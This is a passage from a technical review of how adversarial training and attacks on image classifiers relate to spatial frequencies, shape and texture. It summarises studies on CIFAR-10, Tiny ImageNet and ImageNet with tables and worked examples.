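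Huang and colleagues (2023) found a similar dependence on the dataset. They added either the low or the high frequencies of a perturbation to clean images and measured how far accuracy fell. For the naturally trained network on CIFAR-10, the high-frequency part reduced accuracy more than a low-frequency part of the same bandwidth. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, the low-frequency part reduced accuracy more, and on Tiny ImageNet it caused most of the drop.

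The two behavioural measures give different results for the natural Tiny ImageNet network. It loses most of its accuracy when a filter removes the outer half of the spectrum's width, which suggests that it needs high frequencies, yet attacks harm it mainly through low ones. Both results can hold if the network needs fine detail to tell its many classes apart and is also sensitive to small changes in coarse structure. But a paper that reported only one measure could describe the network as relying on high frequencies or on low ones, depending on which measure it used.

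*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026), a more recent study by a different group, plots the spectra of 20-step $\ell_\infty$ attacks with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The study aimed to improve adversarial training with features from diffusion models, which generate images by learning to remove noise. Attacks on the naturally trained ImageNet vision transformer contained less high-frequency perturbation than attacks on its CIFAR-10 counterpart. The ImageNet transformer still had the strongest middle-frequency response of the three ImageNet models compared, which included an adversarially trained transformer of the same design.

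The plots show each spectrum rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so they compare shapes, not strengths. Suppose one attack has an amplitude of 10 at low frequencies and 4 at high frequencies, and another has 40 and 4. Dividing by the maximum gives high-frequency values of 0.4 for the first and 0.1 for the second, although both attacks contain the same amount there. The apparently lower reliance on high frequencies on ImageNet could therefore be due to a stronger response at lower frequencies.

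The CIFAR-10 plots also included a classifier with no adversarial training, made of a single linear layer on top of a frozen diffusion model. Attacks on it contained few high frequencies, much like attacks on the robust network. The classifier withstood very small perturbations better than the natural network, but it was not competitive with adversarial training. Attacks on a slightly robust network can therefore have a spectrum similar to that of attacks on a robust one.

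### Convolutional networks and transformers

Chen and colleagues passed attacked CIFAR-10 images through a low-pass filter and widened it in steps, so that each step restored more of the picture but also more of the perturbation. They tested four convolutional networks and three vision transformers, all naturally trained. In the convolutional networks, accuracy rose to about 40% and then fell to zero as the filter widened. With only low frequencies present, accuracy was almost the same on clean and attacked images, so the damage came from the middle and high frequencies.

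In the transformers, accuracy also rose and then fell to zero, but the decline began earlier. Accuracy on clean and attacked images already differed by 10 to 20 points when only low and middle frequencies were present. The two kinds of architecture differed in the same way on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet and under four attacks, including PGD and AutoAttack.

In robust convolutional networks, accuracy on attacked images levelled off at the network's ordinary robust accuracy, with no sharp fall at the end of the curve. The gap in accuracy between clean and attacked images opened at low and middle frequencies. The curves in Zhang and colleagues' HFDR paper also levelled off early.

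Because filtered images lack part of their spectrum, Chen and colleagues also made complete images by swapping bands. If $\mathcal{L}_B$ is a mask that keeps the frequencies inside a circle of diameter $B$, the combined image is

$$x_{\text{merged}} = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\left(\mathcal{L}_B \circ \mathcal{F}(x_{\text{adv}}) + (1-\mathcal{L}_B)\circ \mathcal{F}(x)\right),$$

with the attacked image $x_{\text{adv}}$ inside the circle and the clean image $x$ outside it. They also made the opposite combination. Since no band is missing, the network's unfamiliarity with blurred pictures can't explain the result. In a natural ResNet-18, the middle and high frequencies of the attack did most of the damage, and in a robust one the low and middle frequencies did. This is the cleanest behavioural evidence for the difference on CIFAR-10, though it concerns vulnerability and not what the networks use on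 clean images.

Attacks on naturally trained transformers work through low and middle frequencies, as they do on robust convolutional networks, but the transformers' accuracy still falls to zero. The band through which attacks succeed therefore depends on architecture as well as training, and a low-frequency attack spectrum alone doesn't show that a network is robust. Chen and colleagues had no adversarially trained transformers, so their experiments can't show whether adversarial training also moves the vulnerable band in transformers. The benchmark's lower cut-offs for robust ViT and Swin networks suggest that at least the difference on clean images extends to transformers.

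| Study | Data | Model | Measure | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues, 2019 | CIFAR-10 | Natural and robust Wide ResNet | Error under noise of limited bandwidth | Robust network better at high frequencies, worse at the very lowest |
| Maiya and colleagues, 2021 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet, ImageNet | Natural and robust ResNet-18 | Gradients and single-frequency attacks | Weakest band moves from high to low on CIFAR-10 only |
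| Huang and colleagues, 2022 | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20, attacks shown for the robust version only | Attack spectrum, first-layer kernels | Attack mostly at low frequencies; robust kernels smoother |
| Huang and colleagues, 2023 | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | Natural and robust ResNet-18 | Accuracy on filtered images, filtered attacks | Robust network keeps more of its accuracy at every width; most harmful band varies with the dataset |
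| Liu and colleagues, 2023 | ImageNet | 14 architectures, natural and robust | Minimum cut-off on clean images | Lower after adversarial training; ranges overlap between architectures |
| Chen and colleagues, 2025 | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | Natural convolutional networks and transformers; robust convolutional networks | Filtered attacked images, swapped bands | Attacks work at middle and high frequencies in natural convolutional networks, low and middle in the others |
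| Huang and colleagues, 2026 | CIFAR-10, ImageNet | Natural, robust and diffusion-based classifiers | Attack spectrum scaled to 0–1 | Natural network's high-frequency response weaker on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10 |
| Nie and colleagues, 2026 | Kernels only, no images needed | CLIP and its robust version FARE | Difference between kernel spectra | Robust kernels favour low frequencies more |

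## Which visual features do the frequencies carry?

Papers that find robust networks relying on low frequencies often add that these networks recognise objects by shape, while natural networks recognise them by texture. They usually give at most a sentence to how frequencies relate to these features. For instance, Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, treat their frequency results as confirming their shape results, because people tend to think of texture as high-frequency and of shapes and contours as low-frequency. But this association is loose, and simple examples show that texture can be low-frequency and that shapes and contours can be high-frequency.

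### A sharp edge has energy at every frequency

Take a row of 32 pixels, the width of a CIFAR-10 image, with 16 bright pixels (1) followed by 16 dark ones (0). This is the simplest possible outline, a border between an object and its background. The row is the sum of its mean and eight waves, which complete 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 15 cycles. (The even-numbered waves are missing only because the border lies exactly in the middle.) The wave with $k$ cycles has amplitude

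$$a_k = \frac{1}{16\,\sin(\pi k/32)} \approx \frac{2}{\pi k},$$

so the amplitude falls roughly as one over frequency, and a little more slowly near the top of the spectrum.

| Cycles | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amplitude | 0.638 | 0.215 | 0.133 | 0.099 | 0.081 | 0.071 | 0.065 | 0.063 |
| Share of the waves' power (%) | 81.3 | 9.3 | 3.5 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
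| Part of the drop at the border | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

A low-pass filter that keeps waves of up to 4 cycles retains only two of the eight waves but 91% of the power. All eight waves contribute equally to the drop from 1 to 0 between the two middle pixels, so the filtered row drops by only 0.25 there. The low band shows that one side is bright and the other dark, and roughly where they meet. The sharpness of the border comes mostly from the other six waves, so an outline is spread across more than one band.

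Texture isn't tied to high frequencies either, because the main frequency of a regular pattern depends on its spacing in the picture. If a zebra's stripes repeat every 28 pixels in a photograph 224 pixels wide, their main frequency is 8 cycles per image, which most low-pass filters would keep. If the zebra were photographed from half the distance, the stripes would repeat every 56 pixels and their main frequency would drop to 4 cycles per image.

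Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, measured how altering 800 real photographs changed their edges and high-frequency energy. Gaussian blur, an ordinary low-pass filter, left 31% of the high-frequency energy, but it also reduced the match between the edges of the filtered and original pictures to 0.58, where 1 is perfect. A bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but preserves strong edges, kept the match at 0.86 and left 49% of the high-frequency energy. Cutting the photographs into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffling the pieces reduced the match to 0.15 with no loss of high-frequency energy. Blurring therefore damages shape as well as texture, and shuffling can destroy shape without removing any high frequencies.

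### Shape tests on robust networks

Zhang and Zhu altered test images in ways meant to damage either texture or shape. They trained ResNet-18 networks on Caltech-256, a set of photographs in 257 categories, and on two other datasets. For each dataset, they compared one naturally trained network with nine adversarially trained ones. They added an "underfit" natural network, whose clean accuracy was about as low as the robust networks', to check whether low accuracy alone could explain the differences.

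Stylising repaints a photograph in the manner of a randomly chosen painting, which replaces the textures but keeps the layout. Saturating pushes every pixel towards the darkest or brightest value. Shuffling rearranges square pieces of the picture, which breaks up shapes. The table gives accuracies in per cent on Caltech-256. Every row except the top one covers only the images that each network classified correctly before they were altered.

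| Test images | Natural | Underfit | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 83.32 | 69.04 | 66.41 |
| Stylised | 16.83 | 9.75 | 19.75 |
| Saturated (strongest level) | 20.03 | 23.08 | 51.91 |
| Shuffled, 4 × 4 pieces | 51.50 | 33.41 | 20.14 |
| Low-pass filtered | 15.8 | 14.5 | 71.1 |
| High-pass filtered | 16.5 | 17.6 | 3.6 |
| Random frequencies removed | 73.5 | 62.2 | 73.4 |

The robust network in the first four rows had an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. For the three Fourier tests, the paper gives neither the budget nor the filter radius.

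The saturated and shuffled images support Zhang and Zhu's conclusion that robust networks depend more on shape, although the underfit network shows more than half of the extra loss from shuffling. The stylised images support it less well. They keep their layout, but the robust network keeps only 20% of its correct answers on them, three points more than the natural one, compared with 71% on low-passed images. Low frequencies therefore do not seem to be equivalent to shape. Stylising also changes brightness and colour over large areas, so it probably disturbs low frequencies as well as texture.

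Accuracy on stylised images did not rise with robustness either. The network trained with the smallest $\ell_\infty$ budget, 1/255, scored 22.07%, more than the one trained with 8/255, although its accuracy under an attack of 8/255 was 1.7%, compared with 31.2% for the other network. Accuracy on saturated images did rise with the training budget, from 34.80% to 51.91%, but saturation is a poor test of frequency. In Ruderman and Bialek's woodland photographs, turning every pixel black or white barely changed the slope of the spectrum, so the balance between low and high frequencies probably does not explain why the naturally trained network did badly on saturated images.

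*An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training* (Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper, 2023) extended the comparison to larger networks trained on ImageNet. Its main measure was the cue-conflict test, which Robert Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2019. Each picture combines the shape of one category with the texture of another, such as an elephant with a lion's coat, and only the shape's category counts as correct. The table shows some of the results, in per cent, for a convolutional network and a transformer. Adversarial training for the robust versions used perturbations of up to 4/255 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm.

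| Test images | ResNet-50, natural | ResNet-50, robust | XCiT-S12, natural | XCiT-S12, robust | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | 17.42 | 43.05 | 25.55 | 46.80 | 77.55 |
| Low-pass filtered | 38.98 | 38.52 | 46.72 | 39.77 | 56.09 |
| High-pass filtered | 33.67 | 30.70 | 69.84 | 36.95 | 46.43 |
| Silhouettes | 48.12 | 58.75 | 61.88 | 63.75 | 75.31 |
| Edges only | 23.75 | 25.62 | 37.50 | 31.87 | 87.12 |
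| Stylised | 34.38 | 43.25 | 57.75 | 48.75 | 47.12 |

Adversarial training greatly raised the shape score in both architectures, yet accuracy on low-passed images stayed level or fell. The higher shape score therefore doesn't come from classifying better from low frequencies alone. Gavrikov and colleagues suggest that adversarial training makes networks less sensitive to high frequencies, which carry texture, so their answers depend more on global shape. Accuracy on high-passed images fell, which fits this account. Gavrikov and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't explain everything, since accuracy on stylised images rose in the convolutional networks and fell in the transformers.

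These low-pass results look very different from Zhang and Zhu's, where the robust network was 55 points ahead. But Gavrikov and colleagues averaged over several filter strengths and counted all images, while Zhang and Zhu counted only images that the network had classified correctly beforehand. Filter width can also determine which network does better, as Huang and colleagues' curves showed.

The robust ResNet-50 gained more than ten points on silhouettes and only two on edges, which suggests that it had learned to use large areas of light and dark more than contours. A silhouette is a filled area, so it has strong low frequencies, like the step edge. A thin line is more like the single bright pixel, whose energy is spread evenly over the spectrum. Other networks had different results on edges, where a ResNet-18 gained about nine points and the transformer lost nearly six. No robust network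 reached 36% on the edge pictures, where people scored 87%.

### Are natural networks biased towards texture?

The claim that naturally trained networks rely on texture also comes largely from the cue-conflict test. Burgert and colleagues object that the textures in the test's images include colours and pieces of contour, and that they cover the background as well as the object, so the texture category takes up far more of the image. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) had already found that every model it tested gave more shape-based answers when the background texture was less prominent.

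Burgert and colleagues instead suppressed one kind of information at a time and measured what share of its original accuracy each network kept. A conventionally trained ResNet-50 kept 80% after the bilateral filter smoothed away much of the texture, and 83% after they cut each image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. With a 6 × 6 grid, it kept only 28%. They conclude that the network relies mostly on local shape, the parts of objects and their contours. A ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe kept 62% in the 6 × 6 test, and human participants kept 76%.

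The comparison depends on how thoroughly each alteration removes the feature it targets. The bilateral filter left about half of the high-frequency energy, so much texture may have survived, while the shuffling removed most of the shape and added artificial borders between the pieces. Most of the photographs were also among those a ResNet-50 had classified with the highest confidence. Still, Zhang and Zhu's natural network behaved similarly on Caltech-256. It kept 51.50% with a 4 × 4 grid but only 10.84% with an 8 × 8 grid, and a network that could classify images from fine texture alone should have done better.

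If this is right, a natural network's sensitivity to high frequencies may come partly from the sharp contours of an ear or a wheel, so a high score in that band doesn't show that the network uses surface texture. The features a network uses also depend on the task. In Burgert and colleagues' tests, networks trained on satellite and aerial images relied much more on texture, and those trained on medical images relied more on colour.

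They tested no adversarially trained networks. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) reports that such networks have a stronger shape bias than earlier ones but a much weaker one than people, though this result also comes from the cue-conflict test. The rise from 17% to 43% in the ResNet-50 is a real difference between two networks on the same pictures, but it could mean that the robust network ignores fine detail of every kind, since the supposed textures also contain local shape.

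### Usable features in every band

A natural network's poor accuracy on filtered images is also weak evidence about what those images contain. In *A Fourier Perspective of Feature Extraction and Adversarial Robustness*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024) filtered ImageNet to keep one ring of the spectrum at a time, each 15 cycles per image wide. They trained a separate MobileNetV1, a small convolutional network, on each filtered version and tested it on images with the same filter. For comparison, they also tested a network trained on full images.

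| Band (cycles per image) | 0–15 | 15–30 | 30–45 | 45–60 | 60–75 | 75–90 | 90–105 | 105–120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the band (%) | 58.6 | 59.3 | 59.8 | 59.5 | 58.7 | 57.6 | 56.2 | 52.8 |
| Trained on full images (%) | 11.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

On full images, the comparison network reached 73.2%. Every band therefore contains enough information to identify most images from the 1,000 categories, including bands in which people can barely recognise anything, as with the single-image masks. The 90–105 ring has 13 times as many components as the 0–15 disc, so the amount of information per component differs between bands.

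Most categories had similar accuracy in all the bands. If low frequencies carried shape and high frequencies carried texture, we would expect categories with a distinctive outline to do best in low bands and those with a distinctive surface in high ones. Zhang, Luo and colleagues infer that the bands contain redundant parts of the same features. The step edge behaves this way. A filter that keeps only its fast waves leaves ripples that are strongest at the border, so a network could learn to find outlines in any band. The experiment doesn't show whether the retrained networks used outlines, surfaces or both.

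### Frequency shortcuts

A network trained on full images may need only a few of their frequencies. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, use the term "frequency shortcut" for a small set of frequencies that a network relies on to recognise a category. To find one, they removed each frequency in turn from a category's images, ranked the frequencies by how much the loss rose, and kept the top 5%. They then filtered the images of all ten categories in a small subset of ImageNet, leaving only those frequencies.

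With the zebra filter, a natural ResNet-18 still recognised 80% of the zebras, but it also classified 12% of the other images as zebras. With the container-ship filter, it recognised 54% of the ships and mistook 19% of the other images for ships. At least some filters therefore push other images towards the filter's category, as the single-image masks of Karantzas and colleagues may have done.

The zebra shortcut seems to be texture, since the network also classified a person in zebra-print clothes as a zebra with high confidence. When Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues trained the ResNet-18 with stylised images to weaken its use of texture, the zebra shortcut disappeared and one for Siamese cats, which they describe as based on shape, became much stronger. With the cat filter applied, the network still recognised 98% of the cats but also classified 55% of all other images as cats. In a separate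 experiment with artificial images, the network always learned the category confined to a single frequency band first, whether that band was the lowest or the highest. In these tests, natural training therefore favoured whatever separated the categories most easily, with no fixed preference for one end of the spectrum.

Removing one frequency at a time can miss redundant frequencies, as with Classifier A in the earlier toy case. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio therefore tested random combinations of frequencies and narrowed them down in stages (*Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, 2025). They found strong shortcuts for six of the ten categories, while the older one-at-a-time method had found two. For oxen, the frequencies they selected preserved 90% of the correct answers, and those selected by the older method preserved 2%.

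The faster search also allowed all 1,000 ImageNet categories to be studied. Most shortcuts resembled textures. Classifiers did better on categories with shortcuts than on the rest when tested on new photographs and on photographs with noise or blur, but worse on cartoons, paintings and other artistic versions, which lack the original textures. Repeated searches for the aeroplane category in CIFAR-10 found striped patterns that looked alike but ran in different directions, so different sets of frequencies had produced much the same visual feature.

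All of these networks were naturally trained. They also classified categories with shortcuts more accurately than other categories under a one-step attack with a budget of 4/255. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio think this is because textures are robust to such small changes. That is possible, but the same categories were also easier to classify without an attack.

### Robust and non-robust features

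Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed a way to classify features that refers to neither shape nor texture. In their framework, a feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two categories labelled $y = -1$ and $y = +1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst change the attacker may make:

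$$\mathbb{E}[y f(x)] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. Such features can be surprisingly informative. Ilyas and colleagues altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly so that a natural network assigned it to a randomly chosen category. They relabelled the image with that category and trained a new network on the result. Most of the labels looked wrong to a person, but the new network still classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training. In another version, they replaced each original category with the same new one every time, so the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer, and accuracy was still 43.7%.

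Under these definitions, high-frequency features tend to be less robust, although the definitions don't refer to frequency. Suppose a feature measures the strength of a single frequency component, which has standard deviation $\sigma$ across images, and the attacker has an $\ell_2$ budget $\epsilon$. Scaling the feature to variance 1 means dividing by $\sigma$, so the attack lowers its correlation from $\rho$ to $\rho - \epsilon/\sigma$. Photographs vary less at high frequencies, so the same attack does more damage there. With $\rho = 0.3$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$, a component with $\sigma = 10$ keeps a correlation of 0.25, while one with $\sigma = 1$ ends up at −0.2. Robustness also depends on $\rho$, so a low-frequency component with $\sigma = 10$ and $\rho = 0.04$ isn't robust to this attack, while a high-frequency component with a large enough $\rho$ is.

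Ilyas and colleagues prove a related result for two categories with Gaussian distributions. Adversarial training leads the classifier to behave as if every direction in the data varied more than it does. A variance $s$ becomes

$$s_r = \frac{s}{2} + \frac{1}{\lambda} + \sqrt{\frac{s}{\lambda} + \frac{s^2}{4}},$$

where $\lambda$ depends on the budget. With $\lambda = 1$, a variance of 100 becomes about 102 and a variance of 1 becomes about 2.6. Since this classifier divides by the variance, it keeps nearly all its weight on the first direction and only 38% on the second. If the directions were frequency components of photographs, the weight would shift towards low frequencies. Real features, like the step edge, combine many components.

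Trained networks also show only a partial match between robustness and frequency. Wang and colleagues' 2020 image-matching experiment used Ilyas and colleagues' procedure for isolating robust and non-robust features, but its result is ambiguous. In Huang and colleagues' Tiny ImageNet experiment, the low-frequency part of an attack did most of the damage to the natural network, so its low-frequency features must have been vulnerable. The accuracy of Zhang, Luo and colleagues' network trained only on the 0–15 band fell from 58.6% to 0.3% under an attack aimed at that band. However, part of this attack leaked into higher frequencies, to which the network was also extremely sensitive.

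*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features are small parts of meaningful ones, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. Whiskers are fine detail, but neither texture nor meaningless noise. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) adds that some attacks exploit flaws in one particular network and use no predictive feature of the data. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) still describes non-robust features as weak, high-frequency directions, although it calls its own artificial version of them an approximation.

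The meaning of high-frequency content may also depend on the rest of the picture. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, studied 2,140 ImageNet photographs that a robust ResNet-50 classified correctly and a natural one did not. The natural network classified 31.8% of them correctly after a low-pass filter removed everything above 50 cycles per image. They then transplanted the removed frequencies onto photographs that both networks had classified correctly. If those frequencies carried a misleading texture, it should sometimes have misled the natural network there too, but the network repeated its wrong answer for the source photograph in only 0.17% of cases.

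However, the receiving photographs were easy to recognise, because the natural network classified 85.1% of them correctly from their low frequencies alone. The recovery after filtering may also not be specific to high frequencies. Cropping 2% from the edges removed about a third of the photographs from the group that only the robust network classified correctly, and added a similar number of others.

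## Does relying on low frequencies make a network robust?

Adversarial training shifts weight between frequencies even in a classifier with only two inputs. Suppose a linear classifier multiplies a low-band feature by $w_1$ and a high-band feature by $w_2$, adds the results, and answers correctly whenever the total is positive. On a typical image the low-band feature is 3 and the high-band feature is 0.5. Both point towards the right answer, so natural training gives both a positive weight. An attacker who can shift each feature by 1 lowers the total, for non-negative weights, to

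$$(3-1)\,w_1 + (0.5-1)\,w_2 = 2w_1 - 0.5w_2.$$

Any weight on the high band now makes the worst case worse, so adversarial training sets $w_2$ to zero.

If we swap the two signals, the worst case becomes $-0.5w_1 + 2w_2$, and adversarial training drops the low band instead. Whether training keeps a band depends on the size of its signal relative to the attacker's budget. In photographs, low-frequency signals are usually the ones large enough to keep. But relying on them does not guarantee robustness. With a low-band signal of 0.8 and no high-band signal, the classifier would use only low frequencies, and the attacker could still make the total negative.

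### Training on reversed spectra

In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) made this swap in real images by reversing each image's cosine spectrum, so that the lowest frequency changed places with the highest. The reversal loses no information. They trained networks on the reversed images and measured sensitivity by the margin in each frequency band, which is the size of the smallest $\ell_2$ change within that band that alters the network's prediction.

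Naturally trained networks had small margins at low frequencies and large ones at high frequencies on ImageNet and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. In networks trained on the reversed images, the pattern was roughly the opposite. CIFAR-10 was again an exception, where the natural network's margins were similar across the spectrum. After adversarial training, the margins swapped on CIFAR-10 as well. The table gives clean accuracy and accuracy under a 7-step $\ell_2$ attack, in per cent, for adversarially trained networks.

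| Dataset and network | Ordinary images, clean / attacked | Reversed images, clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 98.32 / 76.01 | 98.29 / 74.68 |
| MNIST, ResNet-18 | 98.89 / 80.26 | 98.75 / 81.97 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 82.20 / 52.38 | 73.64 / 37.24 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | 82.90 / 54.86 | 78.32 / 42.32 |

On MNIST, the networks became about equally robust whether the useful signal was at low or high frequencies, so robustness does not require relying on low frequencies. On CIFAR-10, reversing the frequencies lowered robust accuracy by 12 to 15 points, so the signal's position in the spectrum seems to matter there. One possible reason is that convolutional networks suit ordinary pictures, in which neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. Another is that Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues did not tune the training settings for the reversed images.

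The two-feature classifier leaves out one observation by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues. During adversarial training on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the perturbations had almost all their energy at low frequencies, yet the margins grew most at high frequencies. The network thus became insensitive to high-frequency changes even though its training included few of them. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues explain this by saying that training is sensitive to the exact position of the training images. In their experiments with artificial data, shifting the data slightly along one direction could make a network completely insensitive to a different direction.

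### Brain-like networks and blurred inputs

Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023) argue in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information* that robust networks are robust partly because they rely on low frequencies. They started with two networks trained to resemble the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to process visual input. The first was a ResNet-18 that classified greyscale CIFAR-10 images and was also trained to represent two images as similar when mouse neurons had responded to them similarly. The second was a VGG19 that classified greyscale Tiny ImageNet images and was also trained to predict neural recordings from monkeys.

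For each test image, Li and colleagues searched for the smallest $\ell_\infty$ change that made the network give a wrong answer chosen in advance. They measured the half-power frequency of these changes, below which half of their power lies. They also built hybrid images from the low frequencies of one picture and the high frequencies of another, and varied the cutoff between them. The reversal frequency is the cutoff at which the network is equally likely to choose either picture's category, so a lower value means that fewer low frequencies can outweigh the rest. The table compares each network with an ordinary one of the same design, listed first, with frequencies converted to cycles per image.

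| Measure | Mouse-guided ResNet-18 | Monkey-guided VGG19 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean smallest change, in 255ths | 1.34 → 3.09 | 1.93 → 2.64 |
| Half-power frequency | 14.1 → 10.1 | 20.2 → 19.6 |
| Reversal frequency | 8.4 → 5.9 | 13.6 → 12.0 |

The mouse-guided network fits the hypothesis well. Fooling the monkey-guided network took perturbations 37% larger than fooling its ordinary counterpart, but its half-power frequency hardly changed. Li and colleagues suspect that the monkey recordings also contain robust features that are not low-frequency. Mouse neurons also prefer lower frequencies than monkey neurons, at about 2.7 and 16.3 cycles per image respectively, based on the size of the pictures in each experiment.

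They next compared 17 networks for colour CIFAR-10 images, seven of them adversarially trained. Networks that needed larger perturbations tended to have lower half-power frequencies, and a smaller comparison on ImageNet showed the same trend. But this correlation could arise just as well from a loss of sensitivity to high frequencies as from greater reliance on low ones. Suppose a linear classifier has weights of 1, 1 and 3 on a low, a middle and a high component. The best $\ell_2$ attack divides its power in proportion to the squared weights, so 9% goes to the low component and 82% to the high one. If the weight on the high component falls from 3 to 1, the low component's share rises to 33%, although its weight hasn't changed. To cancel the same output, the attacker now needs a perturbation 1.9 times as large.

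Li and colleagues imposed a preference for low frequencies directly by putting a fixed blur in front of a ResNet-18 and training the network behind it. The blur was a Gaussian filter with a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels, which on a CIFAR-10 image halves the amplitude of waves of 4 cycles per image and reduces that of waves of 8 cycles to 6%. Accuracy on clean images was still about 90%, and Li and colleagues report that the blur protected the network against both attacks and common corruptions such as noise. When they varied the width of the blur, accuracy on corrupted images was highest at an intermediate setting. They conclude that a bias towards low frequencies can be too strong and that better principles are needed.

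Adding a fixed blur is an intervention, so its results are stronger evidence than the correlation. But the blur also changes the gradients used for training and for the attack, as Shao and colleagues point out. Some of the benefit could therefore come from easier training or a less effective attack. Later layers can also undo some of the blur, as they can with a gate.

### Low-frequency reliance without robustness

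The 2023 study by Huang and colleagues gives the clearest counterexample. They trained a ResNet-18 only on low-passed images, using a filter half the full width. On CIFAR-10, this network correctly classified 91.45% of images filtered this way and 92.03% of unfiltered ones, so it gained almost nothing from the frequencies above the cut-off. They then attacked it with 20 steps of PGD at a budget of 8/255.

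| Dataset | Low-pass-trained, clean / attacked | Adversarially trained, clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.03 / 0.05 | 81.98 / 51.69 |
| CIFAR-100 | 67.94 / 0.0 | 54.18 / 27.81 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 55.76 / 0.0 | 46.64 / 23.33 |

Attacks on the low-pass-trained networks shifted to the frequencies those networks used. On CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, the perturbation's spectrum showed the square outline of the training filter. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues had trained a DenseNet-121 on similarly filtered CIFAR-10 images and found large margins at high frequencies. Low-pass training apparently makes a network insensitive to high-frequency changes, but it leaves it vulnerable to low-frequency attacks.

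A linear classifier shows how a low band can be vulnerable. Suppose the low band contains one feature with a signal of 3 and twenty with a signal of 0.5, and the classifier gives each a weight of 1. The total is 13 on a clean image. An attacker who can shift every feature by 1 can lower the total by 21, to −8. Removing the high frequencies from the training images would not change this. Adversarial training would drop the twenty weak features and keep the strong one, which would make the worst-case total 2.

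One objection is that the two networks did not use exactly the same frequencies. With a filter of width 8 on CIFAR-10, the low-pass-trained network classified 45.29% of the images correctly, 12.5 percentage points less than the adversarially trained one. Huang and colleagues infer that adversarial training lets a network extract more from the very lowest frequencies. A network trained with a narrower filter would match the adversarially trained one more closely and might resist attacks slightly better.

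The result also conflicts less with Li and colleagues' findings than it seems. Huang and colleagues used a single large budget, and a network can become considerably more robust and still score zero at that budget. Fooling the mouse-guided network took changes averaging 3.09/255 (standard deviation 1.61/255), so a budget of 8/255 would defeat it on nearly every image. Huang and colleagues' experiment shows that relying on low frequencies is not enough to produce the robustness that adversarial training gives, though it could still give a smaller benefit.

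### Steering the network's gradients

Chan, Ong and Tan (2022), in *How Does Frequency Bias Affect the Robustness of Neural Image Classifiers*, left the training images unfiltered and changed the network's sensitivity instead. They took the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which shows how strongly the loss responds to each pixel, and computed the magnitudes $M_1, \dots, M_l$ of its frequency components from lowest to highest. For a single row, their measure of low-frequency bias is

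$$\mathcal{B}_{\text{low}} = \prod_{i=1}^{l} M_i^{\alpha_i},$$

where the exponents fall evenly from 1 to −1. Magnitudes of (4, 2, 2, 1), for example, give a value of 4. Doubling all four gives 4 again, because the exponents sum to zero, so the measure depends only on the balance between frequencies. An extra term in the training loss rewards a high value. The table shows the effect on CIFAR-10, where PGD used 50 steps, 10 restarts and a budget of 8/255.

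| Training | Clean (%) | One-step attack (%) | PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 93.11 | 16.04 | 0 |
| Natural, steered to low frequencies | 93.13 | 15.86 | 0 |
| One-step adversarial | 84.80 | 85.14 | 0.01 |
| One-step adversarial, steered to low frequencies | 79.94 | 53.12 | 46.32 |
| One-step adversarial with GradAlign | 80.07 | 54.26 | 46.97 |
| PGD adversarial | 79.31 | 54.00 | 49.63 |

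Without adversarial examples, steering moved the gradients towards low frequencies but gave no resistance to PGD. When Chan and colleagues added it to one-step adversarial training, accuracy under PGD rose by 46 points. The unsteered network classified 85.14% of images correctly under the one-step attack it had trained on and almost none under PGD, so it had learned to defeat only that attack. GradAlign repaired this failure equally well without a frequency term, by making the gradient point in similar directions at neighbouring images. Steering towards low frequencies may work in the same way, by preventing the network from exploiting a weak attack, so the 46-point gain is not strong evidence that relying on low frequencies causes robustness.

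Chan and colleagues also steered networks towards high frequencies and report that this made them less resistant to PGD. The drop could only be small, because networks given one-step training alone scored no more than 0.52% against PGD on any of the four datasets.

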